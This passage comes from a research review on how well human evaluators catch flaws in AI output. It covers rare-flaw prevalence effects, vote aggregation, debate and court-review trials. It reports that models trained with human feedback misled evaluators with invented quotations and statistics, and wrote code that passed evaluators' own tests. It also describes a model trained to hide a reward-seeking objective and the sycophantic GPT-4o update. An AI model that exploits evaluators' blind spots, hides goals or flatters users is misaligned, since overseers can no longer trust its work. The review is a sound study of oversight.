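The second row has an exception, because students whom Levari and colleagues warned that blue dots would become less common still widened their category of blue. They were told nothing more specific, whereas people in the experiments behind that row knew the rate more exactly and judged medical images, which have right answers. A vague warning may therefore do little to stop widening when the standard is also vague. On this evidence, people who rate replies as "harmful" or "biased" without feedback are at more risk of widening those categories, while people who check code for bugs they know to be rare are at more risk of missing them.

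Feedback also affects later judgments. When novices in the blood-cell experiment went from a block with feedback and rare blasts to one without feedback in which half the cells were blasts, their criterion stayed at about 0.9. With a d′ of around 0.7, they missed about 70% of the blasts, whereas they would have missed about 36% with a neutral criterion. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar carry-over in a large online study of skin lesions. An evaluator who moves from a very reliable AI system to a worse one may likewise keep letting flaws through for some time.

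This result is awkward for developers because feedback also helps evaluators learn which cues to trust. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which found that security professionals miss rare fake IDs, argues against using feedback to reduce such misses. Developers who want evaluators to learn which cues to trust and still catch rare flaws can try to control which items the feedback covers.

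### When a majority is worse than one person

A common remedy for individual mistakes is to have several people judge each item and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined how well this works when flaws are rare. In their first study, they reanalysed two experiments in which students classified blood cells as blasts or non-blasts. The students knew the share of blasts before each block and got no feedback after practice.

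In one experiment, 57 students judged blocks of 80 images. Some saw blocks in which 10% of the cells were blasts, and they missed 51.1% of them. Suppose that three such people judge a blast independently, each with a 48.9% chance of recognising it. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.489³ = 11.7%
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 36.7%

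The total is 48.4%, slightly worse than one person's 48.9%. With seven people it falls to about 47.6%. A majority vote makes the more common answer even more likely, so it helps when each person is right more than half the time and hurts when they are right less often than that. The loss is small because 48.9% is close to half. If each person missed 60% of flaws, a majority vote of nine people would miss 73%.

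This calculation assumes that all blasts are equally hard to recognise. Epping and colleagues call it a special case, but their data agreed with it. When they combined one, three, five or seven real judgments per image, larger groups missed more blasts when 10% of the cells were blasts, and made more false alarms when 90% were. In nearly all the other conditions, including those with 25% blasts, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds.

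Overall accuracy would hide this failure. At 10% prevalence, nine tenths of the cells are sound, and the majority vote judged those better than individuals did, so its overall accuracy could improve even while it missed more of the blasts. The majority vote of the five expert readers who looked for AI-written articles was wrong on only one of 300, but half of those articles were AI-written, and most of the readers caught most of them.

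The group could instead flag an item if any of the three people flags it. With the same 48.9% hit rate and independent judgments, this would catch 87% of the blasts. But if each person wrongly flagged 5% of non-blast cells (an invented figure), the group would flag 14% of them. That may be acceptable when a more careful second check takes little time or effort.

### A field experiment with 290 annotators

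For their second study, Epping and colleagues ran contests on DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants again classified blood cells. A third of the images were known-answer items. People saw the correct answer after judging each of these, and their judgments on them determined their place on the leaderboard. The platform treated the other two thirds as unlabelled and gave no feedback on them. Blasts always made up 20% of this second group.

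The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the known-answer items, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability that the cell was a blast. They randomly assigned the app's users to the four combinations, but users could choose whether to enter a contest, and the analysis covers only those who judged at least 200 images.

When blasts made up 20% of the known-answer items the app gave feedback on, people missed 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the non-blast cells. When blasts made up half of the known-answer items, people missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more non-blast cells, so the two error rates were much closer. The unlabelled images were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the known-answer items. Balancing those items also raised the share of blasts among all the images a person saw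 from 20% to 30%.

Asking for probabilities helped when the researchers combined judgments. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, a group of nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averaging nine probabilities gave a much lower miss rate. Averaging preserves the difference between someone who is nearly sure a cell is sound and someone who thinks it is 45% likely to be a blast, whereas a yes-or-no vote counts both as "no".

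Epping and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with a formula. If q is the stated probability and r the corrected one,

ln(r/(1 − r)) = α ln(q/(1 − q)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the corrected probabilities to the true answers on the known-answer items. An α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and a positive β moves them all towards "blast". For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, a stated 40% becomes 55% and a stated 10% becomes 3%.

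Correcting each person's judgments separately increased the misses. In the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 60% of blasts after correction, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that correction at this level can overshoot, partly because each person judged few known-answer items. But much of the rise should be expected even from well-calibrated individuals, because someone with weak evidence should often conclude that a cell is probably not a blast even when it is one. The participants' original error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. The earlier table shows that the most accurate evaluator with that sensitivity misses 57% of flaws at 20% prevalence and wrongly flags 5% of sound items.

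The group still missed about 55% after averaging nine of these corrected probabilities. If nine people each have some independent reason to think a cell is 40% likely to be a blast, their combined evidence can make a blast very likely, but the average of their estimates is still 40%. In an example set of labels, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

Applying the formula a second time, to the group averages, moved many of these images above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, while false alarms rose to only about 3%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 for one person, so a change of criterion alone can't explain the gain over individuals. In theory, nine fully independent judgments with a d′ of 1.5 could reach 4.5. The improvement also depended on having a group, as misses fell steadily with more judgments per image.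 Without the second correction, they stayed at around 55%.

Image classifiers trained on the labels made much the same errors. Those trained on yes-or-no labels in which 28% of blasts were missed went on to miss 24% of blasts in new images. In the condition where blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the classifiers trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. A model trained on evaluators' verdicts may therefore miss the flaws that most evaluators miss.

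### Choosing known-answer items

Airports already use known-answer items to keep baggage screeners alert. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Students got no feedback on the 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and giving feedback on those, raised detection in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

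The added items helped mainly with targets that resembled them. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and one of these letters appeared in 80% of the added items. Detection of the more frequent letter in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant. In a similar experiment with eye tracking, students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent target, which may explain the difference. An evaluator who keeps meeting planted arithmetic errors may get better at finding arithmetic errors but still overlook invented quotations.

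The added items helped even when they looked like any other display and came without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that the items work mostly by making targets seem more common. The researchers still recommend feedback, because without it people who miss an added target never learn that it was there.

Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Added items also take time to view. Becker and colleagues' first experiment added 50, which increased the number of displays by a fifth.

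*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in AI agents' output to test whether users catch them or approve output out of habit. It also suggests limiting fatigue by dividing long oversight tasks into shifts and moving people between tasks. Planted errors could help show whether these measures are needed. If evaluators miss more of the errors late in a shift but wrongly flag as many sound outputs as before, their attention is probably fading. If they also raise fewer false alarms, they may only have become more reluctant to flag anything.

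### From blood cells to AI output

Epping and colleagues studied blood cells rather than AI output, but there is reason to expect the basic problem to carry over. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people's prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of errors affect how they interpret warning signs. The prevalence effect has also appeared with many kinds of material, in novices and professionals alike. Whether the remedies carry over depends on further conditions.

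The known-answer items must resemble the real flaws in kind and difficulty. The blood cell images did, because the researchers randomly divided one collection into known-answer and unlabelled items. A developer who plants bugs in AI-written code can't be sure that they resemble the real ones. If the planted bugs are easier to see, the corrected judgments will be too confident. Evaluators must also be unable to recognise planted items before they answer, or they will save their effort for those items.

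Combining ratings helps only if individual evaluators have some ability to see the flaw and their mistakes are at least partly independent. If a fluent false statement fools everyone equally, it gets the same average rating as a true one, and no formula can separate the two. Blood cell images were easier in this respect because each contained visible evidence that different people could notice.

The share of flaws among the known-answer items also matters. Epping and colleagues obtained the 9% miss rate with known-answer items that had the same 20% prevalence as the unlabelled images. Balanced items reduce individuals' misses, but a correction fitted to them may overstate how likely a flaw is in ordinary output. The researchers therefore recommend using one set of items for feedback, balanced if necessary, and another with realistic prevalence for measurement. This is harder when flaws are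 much rarer. If 1% of outputs are flawed, a realistic set as large as the experiment's 232 known-answer images would contain only two or three flaws, too few to estimate a miss rate.

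## Human studies of judging answers and code under a time limit

People can classify a portrait or a blood cell in seconds, but checking a program or an answer about a long text takes minutes, because the evaluator has to run the code or go back to the source. Evaluators on a deadline may not have time for that and may instead judge the output by how convincing it looks. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

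### Three minutes per answer, ten per program

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model on people's approval. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters approved outputs that only looked right, this training rewards the model for producing more outputs like them.

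Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. In the other task, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and the researchers had already dropped recruits who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

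Each task used 250 questions. The same evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and nobody saw a question twice. The models were small, seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

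| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | Judgments that were wrong | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell), not just more trusting. On programs, approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points. Approving more right programs would have lowered the error rate, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On reading questions with the task-specific reward, errors rose much more than approvals did, which means that evaluators also turned down more right answers. Wen and colleagues counted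 "not sure" as disapproval, so some of those evaluators may only have been in doubt.

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model's RLHF training. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

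### How the outputs misled people

Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments consistently supported one answer with invented statistics, invented quotations or real fragments of the passage chosen to fit. Some contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF.

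In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After this RLHF, a wrong program could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the program from before, but the evaluator's tests showed only the earlier program to be wrong.

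The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied even more on testing. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### What the deadline contributed

Every evaluator had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the deadline caused the results. Wen and colleagues call their limits "decent yet not redundant" and suggest studying more and less capable evaluators. Researchers could test the deadline's effect by randomly giving some evaluators three minutes and others 30 to judge the same outputs.

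Time probably mattered for the reading questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading that much takes 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so three minutes would cover about a fifth of a passage. An evaluator with half an hour could have read the whole passage and noticed that a quotation was missing. The correct answers had originally come from people without a time limit, so the questions could be answered given enough time, although those people were not shown a misleading argument.

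More time might have helped less with programs. If evaluators had spent another ten minutes writing the same kind of simple test, a program that had passed the first few would probably have passed the new ones too. Repeated tests of one kind, like repeated looks at one picture, tend to miss the same flaws. Evaluators would have had to use the time differently, for example by working through the code line by line or testing very large inputs.

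*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time participants had. Those with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material than those who were short of time. This is consistent with the gain from viewing images for longer, but judging whether a source is trustworthy is a different task from finding a bug or a false claim in a model's answer.

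### Doubts about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training code probably produced much of the effect. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. In their check using GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. Under those conditions, the model could still learn to write convincing answers even though it could not learn to write correct ones.

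Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and the original code, and reward again rose without accuracy rising. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and let the model reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy failed to improve, but the older model or the prompt must have contributed to reward rising at the expense of accuracy.

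They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific training, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their evidence on programs is also weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

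This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on how well people judge answers. Screened, paid evaluators who had three minutes and the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, whatever made the arguments more persuasive. A model could become equally persuasive in other ways, including by writing better in general.

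### Critiques written by a model

If evaluators can't have more time, developers can try to help them use it better by having a model critique each output and list possible faults to check. William Saunders and colleagues proposed this in 2022 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and Nat McAleese and colleagues applied it to code in 2024 in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, which most research on assistance has not done.

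A good critique saves time because checking one suspicious line is much quicker than searching a whole program for it. It can also supply a fact that the evaluator doesn't know. But an evaluator who trusts the critic may look less carefully at everything it did not mention, as the circuit-board inspectors seem to have done with defects that the robot left unmarked. A critic that invents faults also wastes the evaluator's time. Whether critiques help on balance therefore depends on how often the critic is right and whether evaluators can tell when it is wrong.

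### Consulting the model

The simplest form of help is to ask the model about its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies, using questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about any of these subjects. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right about 75% of the questions. Participants knew only that it was usually right.

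In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They gave their own guess, questioned a version of GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's initial answer every time would have scored 75%. The four-point shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The chance of a £6 bonus made no difference.

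People can outperform the model only if they know when to overrule it. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model initially answered wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. This implies that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right, so they lost more by doubting correct answers than they gained by catching wrong ones. Some of these 72 correct answers took little skill, because in 20 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants pieced the answer together from several replies or drew out contradictions, which a more consistent model would produce less often.

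Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, though this result was exploratory. It makes sense, since a person who has seen only the case for the wrong answer may not think of the case against it.

### Twenty minutes of research

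The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They made an initial guess, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also got a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

| | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
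|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research only (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |

After twenty minutes of research, people scored no higher than they would have by accepting every answer. The research questions did not help either, and among the first 67 participants they did slight but significant harm. The questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert to anything useful. The harm did not appear in a second wave of 39 people, who earned $15 for each right answer, but it could easily have gone undetected in so small a group.

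Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements. Someone who spends extra time confirming these may come to trust the conclusion too, without testing the step that fails or judging the answer any more accurately.

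The evidence for bias is only suggestive, because the sources may have been misleading enough to non-experts that even an open-minded person would have drifted towards the wrong answer. Telling the two explanations apart requires people who research the same questions without seeing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people and did not assign them at random.

Those ten people matched the others on average, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is consistent with the model's answer pulling everyone who saw it towards the same score. That effect would also make people's mistakes more alike, so combining their judgments would help less.

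In a more encouraging study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. The longer conversations may have been about the hardest questions, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the conversations did harm.

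### Debate

Debate should counter one-sided persuasion because two models argue for opposite answers, and each can strengthen its case by pointing out the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. A judge therefore had at most about 600 words to read, which would take two to three minutes, and the published procedure mentions no limit on reading time. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

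Judges first said what they believed about the general subject, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two specific claims, read the debate and chose again. Other people instead had a consultation, where they could question a single model that argued for one of the two claims, which could be true or false.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
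| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| – right about the general subject (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| – wrong about the general subject (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Consultation (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| – right about the general subject (48) | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 → 73 |
| – wrong about the general subject (32) | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 → 74 |

After the debate, 19 people switched to the right claim and four switched away from it. The overall gain was significant (p = 0.028). Consultation left accuracy about the same but raised confidence by 16 points, more than debate did.

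The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates how much debate helps. These judges happened to start below chance, so their accuracy would have drifted up towards 50% if reading had merely led some of them to guess again, and 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. No control group answered twice without a debate or read a neutral text of the same length. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

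In the same paper, another 232 people read debates of the same kind before discussing the claims. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly above chance. This ten-point gain is more believable than the 16-point one.

Combining three judges' answers improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Like the 20 minutes of research, extra time spent discussing the claim in a chat made people more confident but not more accurate. After three to ten minutes of discussion, confidence had risen by about five points, while accuracy had gone from 63.0% to 62.2%.

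Earlier experiments with human judges had mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages, but that debate worked better than consultation when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Recchia and colleagues add that in work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges agreed more with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate when a consultant might be arguing for either side. Debate seems to help most when it gives judges facts they lack. For example, judges learned from the debate on supersonic aircraft that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, a fact they could use without being good at judging arguments.

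### Ten minutes per court case

Help from a model worked better in a trial where evaluators could quickly check its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant had not responded, so the court could rule for the debt collector without a hearing. Court staff in Los Angeles must first check more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages, and they spend about four minutes per case.

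In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They decided which of seven requirements each case met. Some of the students, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on in the original file.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time and students without it 88%. Students with the assistant took 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 49 for those without it. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Unlike the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the students who used the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone, although their one-point lead was not shown to be significant.

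With the assistant, students mainly made fewer wrong rejections on one question and missed fewer defects on the other. When checking whether the debt was recent enough, students without the assistant caught 29 of 32 defects but wrongly rejected about 42 sound cases. With it, they caught 31 and wrongly rejected about 23. When checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11, but raised about five more false alarms. Their d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, while accuracy rose only from 90% to 91% because so few cases were defective. With only 18 defects, the size of this gain is uncertain.

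Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on questions that students working alone got right. Students with the assistant lost less from accepting these mistakes than they gained from its correct advice.

The assistant's design may explain much of its success. It first picked out quotations and tables, then searched for them in the original file and discarded any it could not find. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also saw quotations, but some were invented, and three minutes left little time to look for them in the passage. Readers save time when they can trust that quotations are real; otherwise they have to check them or risk being misled. Quotations also suited this task because the court's requirements mostly concerned facts that appeared somewhere in the file. They would not be enough to show whether a legal argument is sound.

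Worledge and colleagues did not vary the time limit either. Students without the assistant took about six minutes per case on average, so most probably finished with time to spare. Worledge and colleagues expect a shorter limit would make the assistant more useful for catching defects, because unaided reviewers would run out of time, but would reduce the difference in speed between aided and unaided reviewers. The trial's software also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so students who ran out of time would have missed any defects in those requirements.

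The court had granted all 92 requests in one sample, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The students had more time than court staff, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so the comparison can't show how much having only four minutes worsened the court's decisions.

### Whose judgment comes first

Whether an evaluator forms a view before or after seeing the model's answer matters because agreement between two judges is only informative if they reached their views separately. Suppose that an evaluator and a model are each right 75% of the time on questions with two answers, and that their errors are independent. The odds that each is right are 3 to 1, so when they agree, the odds that their shared answer is correct are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the evaluator instead reads the model's answer first and goes along with it, the answer is still only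 75% likely to be correct.

When a person's first guess conflicts with a model's answer, the person should usually trust whichever is more accurate on average. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants' initial guesses were right 55% of the time, or odds of about 1.2 to 1, while the model's odds of being right were 3 to 1. When the two disagreed, the odds therefore favoured the model by about 2.5 to 1. An independent first guess was of little use unless participants could tell which of their guesses were much more likely than average to be right.

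People who commit to an answer first may then defend it. Carro and colleagues' judges gave their answer before the debate, and those who were less confident in it gained about four points more, though this difference was not significant. Writing down a first guess also does not reliably protect people from the model's influence. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers all wrote one down, but still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them.

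None of these experiments varied the order. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies and in the debate experiment always answered first, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators and the assisted law students saw the model's verdict from the start. The nearest test is in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, in which people could use a language model early in the task, late, throughout or not at all. Among those with sufficient time, people without a model scored 44.3% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 39.0% for those with late access only, 37.7% for those with early access only and 34.0% for those with access throughout. Only the gap between full access and no access was significant, so early and late access may be equally good. The timing of access made no significant difference to scores on relevance and stance.

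Under a deadline, asking for an independent judgment first also takes time that the evaluator could spend checking the model's evidence. For the law students, that would have meant searching 55 pages before seeing which passages the assistant had found. A developer could instead have some evaluators judge the output unaided and others check the model's case for it. But hiding the model's answer only works if evaluators can't guess it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it says it shares human goals already knows what the model will say, and may expect the answer to be right because the model usually is.

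## Evidence from red-teaming, pre-release testing and everyday use

The law students who checked court files had a list of requirements, and the researchers knew how many defects there were. Testers and ordinary users of AI systems usually choose their own questions, stop when they like and never learn what they missed. Their records show how people supervise AI in real work, but without a comparison group, the records rarely show whether more time or practice would have changed the result.

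### Searching a model for a planted goal

Researchers can find out what testers miss by planting a fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, and to hide this goal. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then had up to three days to investigate the model. Three teams had the training data and full access to the model. They found the goal by searching the data, trying to provoke odd behaviour and using interpretability tools, which examine what a model represents internally. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the goal.

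All four teams had the same time limit, so the audit can't show whether the team with restricted access would have succeeded with another week. The effect of access is also uncertain because there were so few teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. Access is still the more likely explanation, because the successful teams used evidence that the restricted team couldn't see, and further conversation with the model might never have revealed it.

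### Time and attempts in red-teaming

Most red-teaming has no planted faults to find, so researchers count successful attacks. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people had 45 minutes each to make a language model produce harmful output. They made 82 attempts, about one per person every 11 minutes, of which 52 succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. Attempts averaged 6.7 exchanges with the model, and participants rated the effort higher than any other kind of strain.

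Testers would almost certainly have had more successes in a 90-minute session, but they might not have found more kinds of fault. A tester who finds a trick that works can repeat it, and a tired tester may have little reason to look for another. Since every session had the same planned length, the totals can't show how quickly new discoveries become rarer. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to shorter or longer sessions and count distinct faults.

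*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a more controlled exercise. Forty red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings, which differed in how much computation the model used before answering. The testers did not know which setting they faced, and the order was random. They had to find 20 new successful prompts for each setting, and the researchers recorded the average number of attempts per success. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest setting.

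The random order kept practice and fatigue from favouring one setting over another, but the comparison doesn't show whether the testers improved. Researchers could use the same measure to test that if they kept the model fixed and gave randomly chosen testers more practice. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, a tester needs 1/p attempts on average, so if practice halved that average, it would have doubled p.

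Comparing separate exercises is riskier because their instructions usually differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analysed 20,812 simulated attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples or described the risk in broad terms, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Human testers may respond differently to such instructions, but if they find more faults in a two-hour exercise than in a one-hour exercise with different instructions, the extra hour isn't the only possible reason.

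### Running the same prompt again

A language model can give a harmless reply to a prompt many times and then a harmful one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much testers miss by trying each prompt only a few times. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of safety tests, through two small models, trying each prompt first five times and then 150 times.

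| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt produced more than 28,000 replies per model, which was enough to estimate the overall failure rate. But five runs are too few to learn much about any one prompt. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs and a 22% chance of passing all 150. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed in all five runs, 790 produced an unsafe reply in the longer test.

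At ten seconds per reply, a person would need almost 2,400 hours to read the longer test's output for one model, so Broadwater and Broadwater had an AI model judge the replies. One of the researchers also labelled 200 replies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The human and AI labels matched on 80% of them, and about a fifth of the replies that the AI judge had labelled unsafe were acceptable by the researcher's standard.

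Repetition magnifies the effect of such mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, it would flag about 14% of safe prompts at least once in 150 runs. The number of newly discovered failures may therefore be well above the true number, although the overall unsafe rate would barely change.

Testers can't run every prompt 150 times, but they can choose which ones to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five runs to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The tenth of prompts that it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's later failures and 19% of Gemma's. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well. A human tester could follow that rule without any program, by retrying questions close to those that have already gone wrong. (The judge's mistakes may also cluster around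 certain topics, so some of this success could lie in predicting false alarms.)

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 is the best-known case of a systematic defect that passed pre-release testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off, mainly in tone and style, but OpenAI decided to release it.

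OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Short comparisons may have missed what longer exposure revealed, because a pleasant compliment becomes tiresome by the fiftieth time. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lends this some support. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

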